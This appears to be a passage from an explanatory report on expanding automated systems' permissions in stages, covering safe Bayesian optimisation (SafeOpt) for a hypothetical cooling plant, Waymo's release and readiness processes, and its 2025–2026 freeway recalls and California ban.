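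Developers of self-driving prototypes have used a similar sequence. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (Loba, Graubohm and Maurer, 2024) describes the five release stages of UNICARagil, a German research project that built four vehicles from scratch. People first drove the prototypes manually at up to about 5 km/h, then without that limit. Next came automated driving with safety drivers, a rehearsal of the demonstration without guests, and finally the public demonstration on a test track in May 2023. A committee approved each stage based on documents whose contents the project had agreed in advance, so the project could trace a delay to a particular missing item.

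### Changing one dimension at a time

The operator grants new permissions one at a time, for the same reason that it doesn't add buildings and widen the range together. If it raised the highest allowed setpoint and let the policy slow the pumps in the same week, and serious excursions then tripled, the engineers wouldn't know which change was responsible and would have to withdraw both permissions.

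Two changes that are safe separately can be harmful together. Suppose warmer water raises the temperature of the hottest room by 0.4°C and slower pumps raise it by 0.3°C. Adding these effects predicts a rise of 0.7°C, but both changes reduce the cooling that reaches the room, and together they might raise it by 1.5°C. The extra 0.8°C is an *interaction*. To measure it, the operator needs all four combinations:

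interaction = *y*<sub>both</sub> − *y*<sub>water only</sub> − *y*<sub>pumps only</sub> + *y*<sub>neither</sub>

With *n* independent building-weeks in each group, each with variance σ², the estimated interaction has variance 4σ²/*n*. The estimated average effect of one change, taken over both settings of the other, has variance σ²/*n*. Measuring the interaction equally precisely therefore takes four times as much data.

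Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Five on/off changes produce 32 combinations but only ten pairs. The operator tests the pairs that affect the same equipment or the same rooms, starting in simulation. Its software blocks untested pairs.

### How SafeOpt admits a new setting

In the third stage, wider setpoints, the operator can change a number in small steps. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, an algorithm for this kind of expansion. It starts from at least one setting known to be safe and adds others only when the data so far imply that they are safe too.

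Let *f*(*x*) be a safety measure at setting *x*, where higher is better, and let *h* be the lowest acceptable value. The algorithm assumes that similar settings have similar results:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′)

where *d* is the distance between two settings and *L*, the *Lipschitz constant*, is the most that *f* can change per unit of distance. SafeOpt estimates *f* with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each setting a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The lower bound is ℓ(*x*) = μ − βσ and the upper bound is *u*(*x*) = μ + βσ, where β sets the level of caution. The algorithm keeps the tightest bounds found so far.

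Each round has four steps:

1. Admit every setting *x*′ for which some already admitted setting *x* satisfies ℓ(*x*) − *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*.
2. Among the admitted settings, mark those that could still be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as every admitted setting's lower bound.
3. Also mark those that could extend the safe set, because *u*(*x*) − *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h* for some *x*′ not yet admitted.
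4. Try the marked setting with the widest gap between its bounds, record the result and update the model.

In the original algorithm, *f* is also the quantity to maximise. The hypothetical operator wants to save energy while keeping rooms cool, so it would need a later version that has separate functions for the goal and each limit.

Suppose no room may be warmer than 26°C. The operator defines *f* as how far the day's hottest room stays below that limit, so *h* is zero. At a setpoint of 5.5°C, the model's estimate is 1.6°C with a standard deviation of 0.2°C. With β = 2, the lower bound is 1.2°C. If each degree of setpoint changes the hottest room by at most 0.8°C, then

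1.2 − 0.8*d* ≥ 0, so *d* ≤ 1.5

and SafeOpt admits setpoints up to 7.0°C. If trials at 7.0°C then give a lower bound of 0.2°C, it can go another 0.25°C. The steps get smaller as the margin runs out. The automatic handover to the fallback controller stays active during all of these trials.

*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) points out that with one setting to adjust, the safe set is always an interval, and its two ends are the candidates for expansion. The 1.5°C step therefore applies in both directions, so the same calculation admits water at 4.0°C. That would keep the rooms cool, but it would waste energy and bring the chiller closer to freezing, which needs its own limit. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) criticises SafeOpt for expanding in every direction, including ones already known to be worse, and proposes a method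 that expands only where the best setting might be.

Sui and colleagues prove that if their assumptions hold, then with a chosen probability SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds one close to the best it can safely reach. It may miss a better setting that lies beyond unsafe ones. For example, if pump speeds between 60% and 70% shake the pipes, SafeOpt will never get from 50% to 80%, even if 80% is safe. It is also little help with the operator's fourth stage, because a chiller is either on or off, with no small steps in between.

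### How the guarantee fails in practice

The operator rarely knows *L*. If the true value in the example were 1.2 instead of 0.8, a move of 1.5°C could reduce the margin by 1.8°C and leave a room 0.6°C too warm. A very high value is safe but slow, since *L* = 8 would permit a move of only 0.15°C. *Transductive Active Learning* notes that the worst-case constant is typically so large that it prevents expansion. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) drops the constant and admits any setting whose own lower bound is above the threshold, so safety depends entirely on the model's bounds.

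Those bounds depend on β, and the value that the theory requires can be enormous. In the notation used here, Sui and colleagues' formula is

β² = 2*B* + 300γ<sub>t</sub> ln³(*t*/δ)

where *B* limits how complicated *f* can be, γ<sub>t</sub> measures how much *t* trials can reveal about it, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Even with *B* and γ<sub>t</sub> both equal to 1, ten trials and a 5% chance of failure give a β of about 211. With a standard deviation of 0.2°C, the bounds would be 42°C either side of the estimate, and no setpoint would ever qualify.

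Engineers therefore usually set β to 2, 3 or 4. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that every implementation they knew of used a shortcut of this kind, which voids the guarantee. They tested β = 2 on 100 random functions, with 10,000 simulated data sets for each. The true function went outside the bounds in an average of 2,727 data sets per function, although the number varied greatly between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, and 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting.

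The second result shows that we can infer little from a proof about the algorithm when a program uses a different β. It covers a single function and a demanding threshold, so 29% is not SafeOpt's general failure rate. Fiedler and colleagues offer two remedies. One calculates β from the data with newer, tighter bounds. The other, LoSBO, guarantees safety without a limit on how complicated the function is, but it still needs a correct *L*. They argue that engineers can judge a maximum rate of change more easily than an abstract measure of complexity. That seems right for a chiller plant, but measuring the rate on the plant takes trials that must themselves be safe.

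### Delayed effects and drifting equipment

Sui and colleagues assumed that one decision does not change the conditions for the next. This suits their experiments, which used synthetic functions, recorded film ratings, and recorded muscle responses in rats with spinal injuries. In a building whose walls store heat, however, earlier heating changes the conditions for later decisions.

Suppose the hottest room stays 0.6°C below its limit on the first day at a setpoint of 7.0°C, but the walls keep warming and the margin settles at 0.1°C after a week. If we ignore measurement error, the algorithm would extend the permitted setpoint range by 0.75°C using the first day's margin, but by only about 0.13°C using the settled margin. The operator can reduce this overestimate by treating a week at one setpoint as a single trial, but the expansion then takes seven times as long.

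Equipment also changes, but SafeOpt assumes that a setting found to be safe stays safe. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) warns that this assumption fails in changing environments. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) adds limits on how fast the safety measure can change over time, and uses them to carry the safe set from one step to the next.

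A simple version for the invented operator would subtract an allowance for the measurement's age from the lower bound on the margin. If dirt in the heat exchangers reduces the margin by at most 0.05°C a week, a lower bound of 1.2°C measured eight weeks ago now counts as 0.8°C. The permitted move falls from 1.5°C to 1.0°C, and after 24 weeks without a new trial it falls to zero. This allowance covers gradual wear but not sudden faults, such as a valve sticking overnight.

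Weather is easier to handle because the operator can measure it. In *Safe Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Room Temperature PID Control Tuning*, Fiducioso, Curi and colleagues (2019) included outdoor temperature in their model when tuning a room's heating controller. They simulated one room with Swiss weather data from 21 October to 14 March, which allowed only about 145 trials of one day each. They found SafeOpt's exploration too slow, so they replaced its fourth step with a rule that tried the most promising admitted setting. The tuning cut a combined score for slow heating, overshoot, valve movement and energy use by 32% compared with the existing settings. They call the method provably safe, but they set β to 2, the shortcut that Fiedler and colleagues later found unreliable.

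### A trial on a real machine

*Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021) tests GoOSE on a real rotating machine. GoOSE wraps another optimiser in a safety check similar to SafeOpt's. The experimenters suddenly changed either the machine's damping or the feed-forward gain, which sets how strongly the controller acts before any error appears. Each change altered the best controller settings, and GoOSE found good new settings every time without breaking the limits on safety or tracking error.

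In another test, the system drifted slowly. The experimenters made the model less certain about older measurements, which slowed learning but avoided any breach of the limits. The test took 300 iterations. At one trial a day in a building, that would take almost ten months, and the season would change several times. The experiments are good evidence that this kind of expansion can work on physical equipment, but weaker evidence that it can work on a plant whose mistakes take a week to appear.

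### Operational design domains

Developers of self-driving cars describe the permitted states with an *operational design domain* (ODD). The standard definition, from the engineering association SAE International, is the set of conditions in which a driving system is specifically designed to function. These conditions include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the kinds of road and traffic that must be present or absent. A simple example would be "city streets in Phoenix, up to 45 miles an hour, without heavy rain."

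The ODD lists only conditions, while the operating range used for the cooling policy also includes actions. A car also can't always hand over to another controller when conditions move outside its ODD. If fog forms during a trip with nobody at the wheel, the system itself has to detect it and bring the car to a safe state, for example by pulling over.

### Waymo's readiness process

According to a Waymo paper (2020), the company at that time began with manual driving in each new place or set of conditions, then used automated driving with a trained operator on board, and removed the operator only after a separate review. It required a new readiness decision for a software release, a major hardware change, a new mode such as driverless operation, or a significant expansion of the operational design domain (ODD). For example, approval for residential streets with a 25 mph limit might not cover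 the same car on faster roads.

By September 2020, Waymo had driven over 20 million miles in self-driving mode, but only 74,000 of them without a human driver. By the rule of three, even a perfect record over 74,000 miles could not rule out a rate of one serious crash every 25,000 miles. The company therefore relied heavily on simulation. When an operator took over during a test drive, engineers simulated what the software would have done next and how other road users would have reacted. They compared the predicted collisions with those in human driving at each level of severity. These predictions depend on a good model of how people react, and Waymo acknowledged that such modeling was still an active area of research.

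Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, give Waymo's later account. Each release goes through twelve criteria, which cover:

- hazards in the whole system, cybersecurity, and whether each requirement has passed its tests;
- avoiding collisions in staged conflicts, and predicted collision rates per million miles;
- blocking traffic, obeying road rules, and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists;
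- situations that could cause severe injury, and the worst plausible result of each known bug;
- the handling of open risks, and monitoring after release.

The owner of each method reports on the release, a committee of senior staff makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins. No criterion automatically outranks the others, and the final judgement is partly qualitative, though Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked deployments in the past. The invented operator, by contrast, requires its policy to pass every guardrail.

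When the board approves a release, it also decides how the release may expand. It can exclude a new condition, such as denser fog, and it approves the pace of the rollout across the fleet. It also caps the total mileage and divides it between cities. If a release might cause up to two injury crashes per million miles, a cap of 500,000 miles keeps the expected number to at most one. The division between cities matters because light rain within the same ODD can be rare in one city and common in another.

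All the paper's authors worked for Waymo. The paper does not publish the targets, so outsiders can see which questions the company asks but cannot check whether a given release passed. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a vehicle is ready. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure and then on minimum values. That order makes sense, but until they agree on minimum values, the public has to rely on each company's private thresholds.

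### How other companies decide to progress

Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people for *In the Driver's Seat*. The interviewees developed or tested self-driving systems at nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium. The interviews lasted about an hour and covered how the companies plan tests and decide when they have tested enough.

Song and colleagues found no universal criterion for moving to the next stage. Companies combined preset requirements, measures such as collisions and the range of situations tested, comparisons with human drivers, and engineering judgement. One participant described releases in phases with mileage targets. Another said it was hard to know how many road miles were enough. Two admitted they partly relied on experience when the boundary was unclear, and two said time and resources affected how much testing they did.

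No participant reported a generally effective way to decide what counts as "safe enough". One treated passing a fixed set of certification scenarios as the minimum, and comparison with human driving as a higher standard.

The study had only nine participants, and the researchers already knew seven of them or found them through earlier collaborations. The researchers also relied on what participants told them and did not inspect test records. The study therefore can't show how common each practice is. But if a standard threshold were in wide use, at least some of the participants would probably have mentioned it.

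### California's separate permissions

In California, Waymo needs approval from the state as well as from its own board. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the ODD, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. Waymo was already carrying passengers under a "Phase I Driverless" permit when it asked the commission's staff to approve a revised passenger safety plan, after the DMV approved a larger area on 17 March 2025. It wrote to the commission again after the DMV approved another expansion on 21 November 2025.

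The permissions also distinguish between testing and public service. According to Waymo's later letter, the DMV approved a new vehicle, based on a Zeekr platform and now called the Ojai, for the company's driverless testing and deployment domains. The area, the vehicle and the type of operation can therefore change separately, which helps investigators trace a fault, as does the operator's rule of one change at a time. Changing them separately does not by itself show that a particular combination, such as a new vehicle in a new city, has been tested enough.

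### Fixed mileage or evidence about a hazard

A regulator could also require a fixed number of miles before each new stage. Such a rule is easy to understand and check, and a company can't quietly change it after seeing the results. Driving those miles also exposes the car to situations nobody thought to list.

But most miles are ordinary, just as most site-days are mild. If a rule requires 50,000 miles and dense fog covers 0.1% of them, the car drives only 50 miles in it. A company could also meet the rule on empty roads at noon and then ask to operate downtown at night.

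The strength of evidence about a specific hazard depends on how many times the car has encountered it. Suppose the car meets a fire engine blocking its lane once every 5,000 miles. The 50,000 miles would include about ten such encounters, and even if the car handled all ten, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 encounters without a failure, or 1.5 million miles of ordinary driving. Staging 300 encounters on a closed track would take 20 days at 15 a day. They would have to vary in speed, light and position so that the car doesn't just repeat one easy test.

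Tests for known hazards can't find unknown ones, so general mileage is still necessary. The rate at which new kinds of dangerous situation appear is a useful measure, and Waymo includes it in its criterion for severe injuries. If 12 kinds have appeared exactly once in 50,000 miles, a standard statistical estimate (Good–Turing) suggests that another new kind will appear about every 4,200 miles. The company should then keep looking for new kinds before it expands, even if it has completed the required mileage.

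The best rule would therefore combine a minimum mileage with a minimum number of encounters for each serious hazard, and require more of both after a major software change. Regulators would need access to the companies' definitions, because a developer that chooses its own list of hazards can leave out the difficult ones.

The invented operator uses the same kind of rule for hot weather. The policy may keep control above 28°C only after it has run for 300 site-days, including at least 100 on which the outdoor temperature reached 25°C to 28°C. Without the warm-day requirement, ten buildings could complete the 300 site-days in a mild April with no warm afternoons. If the summer also has too few warm days, the limit stays at 28°C until the following year.

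## Waymo's freeway service, 2025 to 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways without a driver in November 2025 and stopped a year later, after its cars had repeatedly driven into lanes closed for construction. It had also suspended freeway service that spring and resumed it in the summer, so the case can be used to examine both the decision to stop and the decision to return.

### The launch and the first restrictions

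The service opened on 12 November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* reports that the service started with riders who had opted in to trying new features. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that before the launch, Waymo tested the cars over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads, and worked out procedures with the California Highway Patrol.

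Freeways have few pedestrians and no complicated junctions. Understanding AI notes that Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, could drive on them in 2013 with an employee supervising, and that the hard part is removing the supervisor. Speed is one reason, because a car travelling at 100 km/h needs about six times the braking distance of one at 40 km/h. If a remote helper takes ten seconds to answer a question, the faster car travels almost 280 metres in that time.

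Waymo described the first failures in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee began a series of meetings about these events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved the cars' awareness of closures and response to them. The filing does not list the affected roads or the date the restrictions ended. Waymo still continued to expand, adding freeway trips in Miami in May.

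### Flooding: fewer roads and less weather

Also on 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but its software slowed the car instead of stopping it.

Waymo had no software fix, so that day it changed the cars' maps and added weather rules to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo owns all its cars and can update them remotely, so a recall does not mean taking them to a garage. NHTSA replied that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and had to submit an amended report.

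The restriction came quickly but may have been too narrow. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A weather-based rule can keep cars off the road during a storm, but it can't identify every street where water will collect.

### The May pause and the July return

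On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes closed for active construction in the Bay Area. Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo that entered a construction zone on Highway 101. He said the car went through the cones and sped up, and that a highway patrol car then chased it (Attack of the Fanboy, *San Francisco man says he feared for his life*). According to SFist (2026), a second video he posted showed that a remote operator had taken over the car before this began, so it is unclear how much the software did on its own.

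The Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and addressed the root causes. Freeway trips had already stopped in all four markets that had them by the time of the recall. The Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on the recall on 8 June. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles capable of driving on freeways without a driver.

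The report NHTSA received on 17 June described the remedy only as better software and additional procedures. According to the amended version of 2 July, the new software was better at recognising freeway construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available for cars that entered one.

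Waymo started installing the software on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. It began carrying passengers on freeways again at the end of July, starting in Phoenix. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) quoted Waymo's public explanation that it had made updates "designed to improve performance around freeway construction zones". This explanation did not include evidence of how well the updates worked, and the recall filing contained no test results, although Waymo may have had good ones.

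### The November ban

Waymo added freeway trips in Austin in September, which brought the service to five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

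Two November incidents led to the ban. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. That day, Waymo adjusted where its cars could drive to reduce the risk of entering closed lanes, according to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* Three more incidents followed on 9 November.

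On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, for both testing and passenger service. Waymo suspended freeway trips in its other markets the same day, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The ban became public on 17 November.

| Date in 2026 | Trigger | Who ordered it | What Waymo's cars had to stop doing | Condition for return |
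|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 20 April | Six entries into closed ramps in Phoenix | Waymo's Field Safety Committee | Some freeway driving | Better awareness of closures and response to them |
| 20 April | One car failed to stop for floodwater | Waymo | Driving on faster roads where and when flooding was likely | No published test; final remedy in development |
| 19 May | Seven cars in closed lanes in the Bay Area | Waymo's Field Safety Committee | Freeway trips in all four markets | Root causes found and addressed |
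| 6 November | Probably the closed-lane incidents since 1 October | Waymo | Driving in some places with a risk of closed lanes | None published |
| 11 November | The incidents of 5 and 6 November | California DMV | All driverless freeway driving in California | Evidence that satisfies the DMV |
| 11 November | The ban and the recent incidents | Waymo | Freeway trips with passengers in other states | An evaluation by Waymo, with no published threshold |

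In the spring, Waymo set the conditions for its return and judged whether it had met them. In November, the DMV took over that judgement for California. It wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. It has not published a required number of tests or a maximum failure rate, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the review will be.

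Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November and announced them the next day. The closed-lane recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The other concerns how the cars respond to police officers directing traffic at intersections. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that this second recall follows a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the software update for the traffic-control fault on 6 November, but it still had no final remedy for the closed-lane fault on 30 November. In the interim, it kept the cars off freeways, except for tests it said it would continue with trained specialists behind the wheel.

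### Why the July return did not hold

The filings and the DMV's statement establish that Waymo updated every affected car and that the same kind of failure came back within months, but not why it came back. Several explanations are plausible, and more than one may be right.

The remedy may have been too narrow to help on 6 November, when police were slowing traffic on an open freeway. According to Waymo's filing, the remedy improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles when the cars detected that they might be in a construction zone. But its narrowness can't explain what happened on US 101 the day before, because those three cars entered the kind of construction zone the remedy was meant for.

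Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, attributes the trouble to Waymo's move to "end-to-end" AI, which learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. In comments to The Verge that Clubic reports, he said such a system can have trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones. This fits what happened on 18 May. However, Waymo's filing gives two possible causes for those seven entries: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A car with the second fault might recognise the cones and still drive between them, so better recognition alone would not stop it. The filing does not break down the seven cars by cause.

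Waymo may also have had too little experience with freeway closures after the update. Suppose its cars met 100 closures between 25 June and the end of July and entered none of them. By the rule of three, they could still have been entering up to 3% of closures. At that rate, about 370 closures in the autumn would produce 11 incidents. The closure counts are invented, since Waymo has not published the real ones.

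Better information about roadworks could prevent some of these failures. Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, said agencies that manage construction were already working to send closure data directly to vehicles, according to Attack of the Fanboy. This should help with planned closures like those in Phoenix, but it would help less with sudden ones, such as a police roadblock set up minutes earlier.

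The three incidents on 9 November are harder to explain as bad luck, because Waymo had narrowed the operating range three days earlier to prevent such incidents. Either the new limits still allowed driving in some of the dangerous places, or the company did not yet know which conditions caused the failures.

Another of Waymo's remedies may have failed. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because its cars had passed stopped school buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software update had worked. Most of the violations the agency is examining happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. The two faults may be technically unrelated, but in both cases installing an update was poor evidence that the problem was solved.

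### Fewer crashes and repeated failures

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* cites the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The number of Waymo accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company also put more cars on the road.

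These figures can be right even if the cars handle freeway construction badly. According to Waymo, none of the 11 incidents in October and November caused a collision, so they add nothing to a count of crashes. An average over all roads can also hide a high risk on a few of them. Suppose human drivers have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles on every kind of road, and driverless cars have 0.01 on roads other than freeways, or 95% fewer. If 2% of the driverless miles are on freeways and the cars crash there at twice the human rate, their overall rate rises only to about 0.018, which is still 91% below the human rate.

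Waymo points out that nobody was hurt in the incidents, and says it continues to operate safely on surface streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week. The DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering places where people were working. The DMV's concern is reasonable even without an injury, because eleven entries without a collision are compatible with a collision risk as high as 24% per entry, and a road worker hit at freeway speed would probably die.

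When Waymo paused the freeway service in May, it also said that its cars safely navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At 10,000 a day, the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November would include 400,000 passages through construction zones. The autumn incidents would then amount to one in every 36,000 passages, which looks reassuring.

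But the published figure also covers other roads, and may consist mostly of roadworks on city streets, where a car can slow down and go round a few cones. The freeway failure rate should be calculated from the number of closed freeway lanes and ramps that the driverless cars encountered. Waymo has not released that number, and the rate depends heavily on it. To take two invented figures, the 11 incidents would mean one failure in about 730 encounters if there were 200 encounters a day, but one in 73 if there were 20.

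The daily figure also comes from May, before Waymo expanded its freeway service to Austin, and it covers only safe passages, not all encounters. Waymo has not explained what it considers a construction zone or whether passing one long site can count more than once.

The incidents were also clustered, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. If several cars met the same badly marked closure, Waymo would also need to report the number of separate closures its cars met and the number that at least one car entered.
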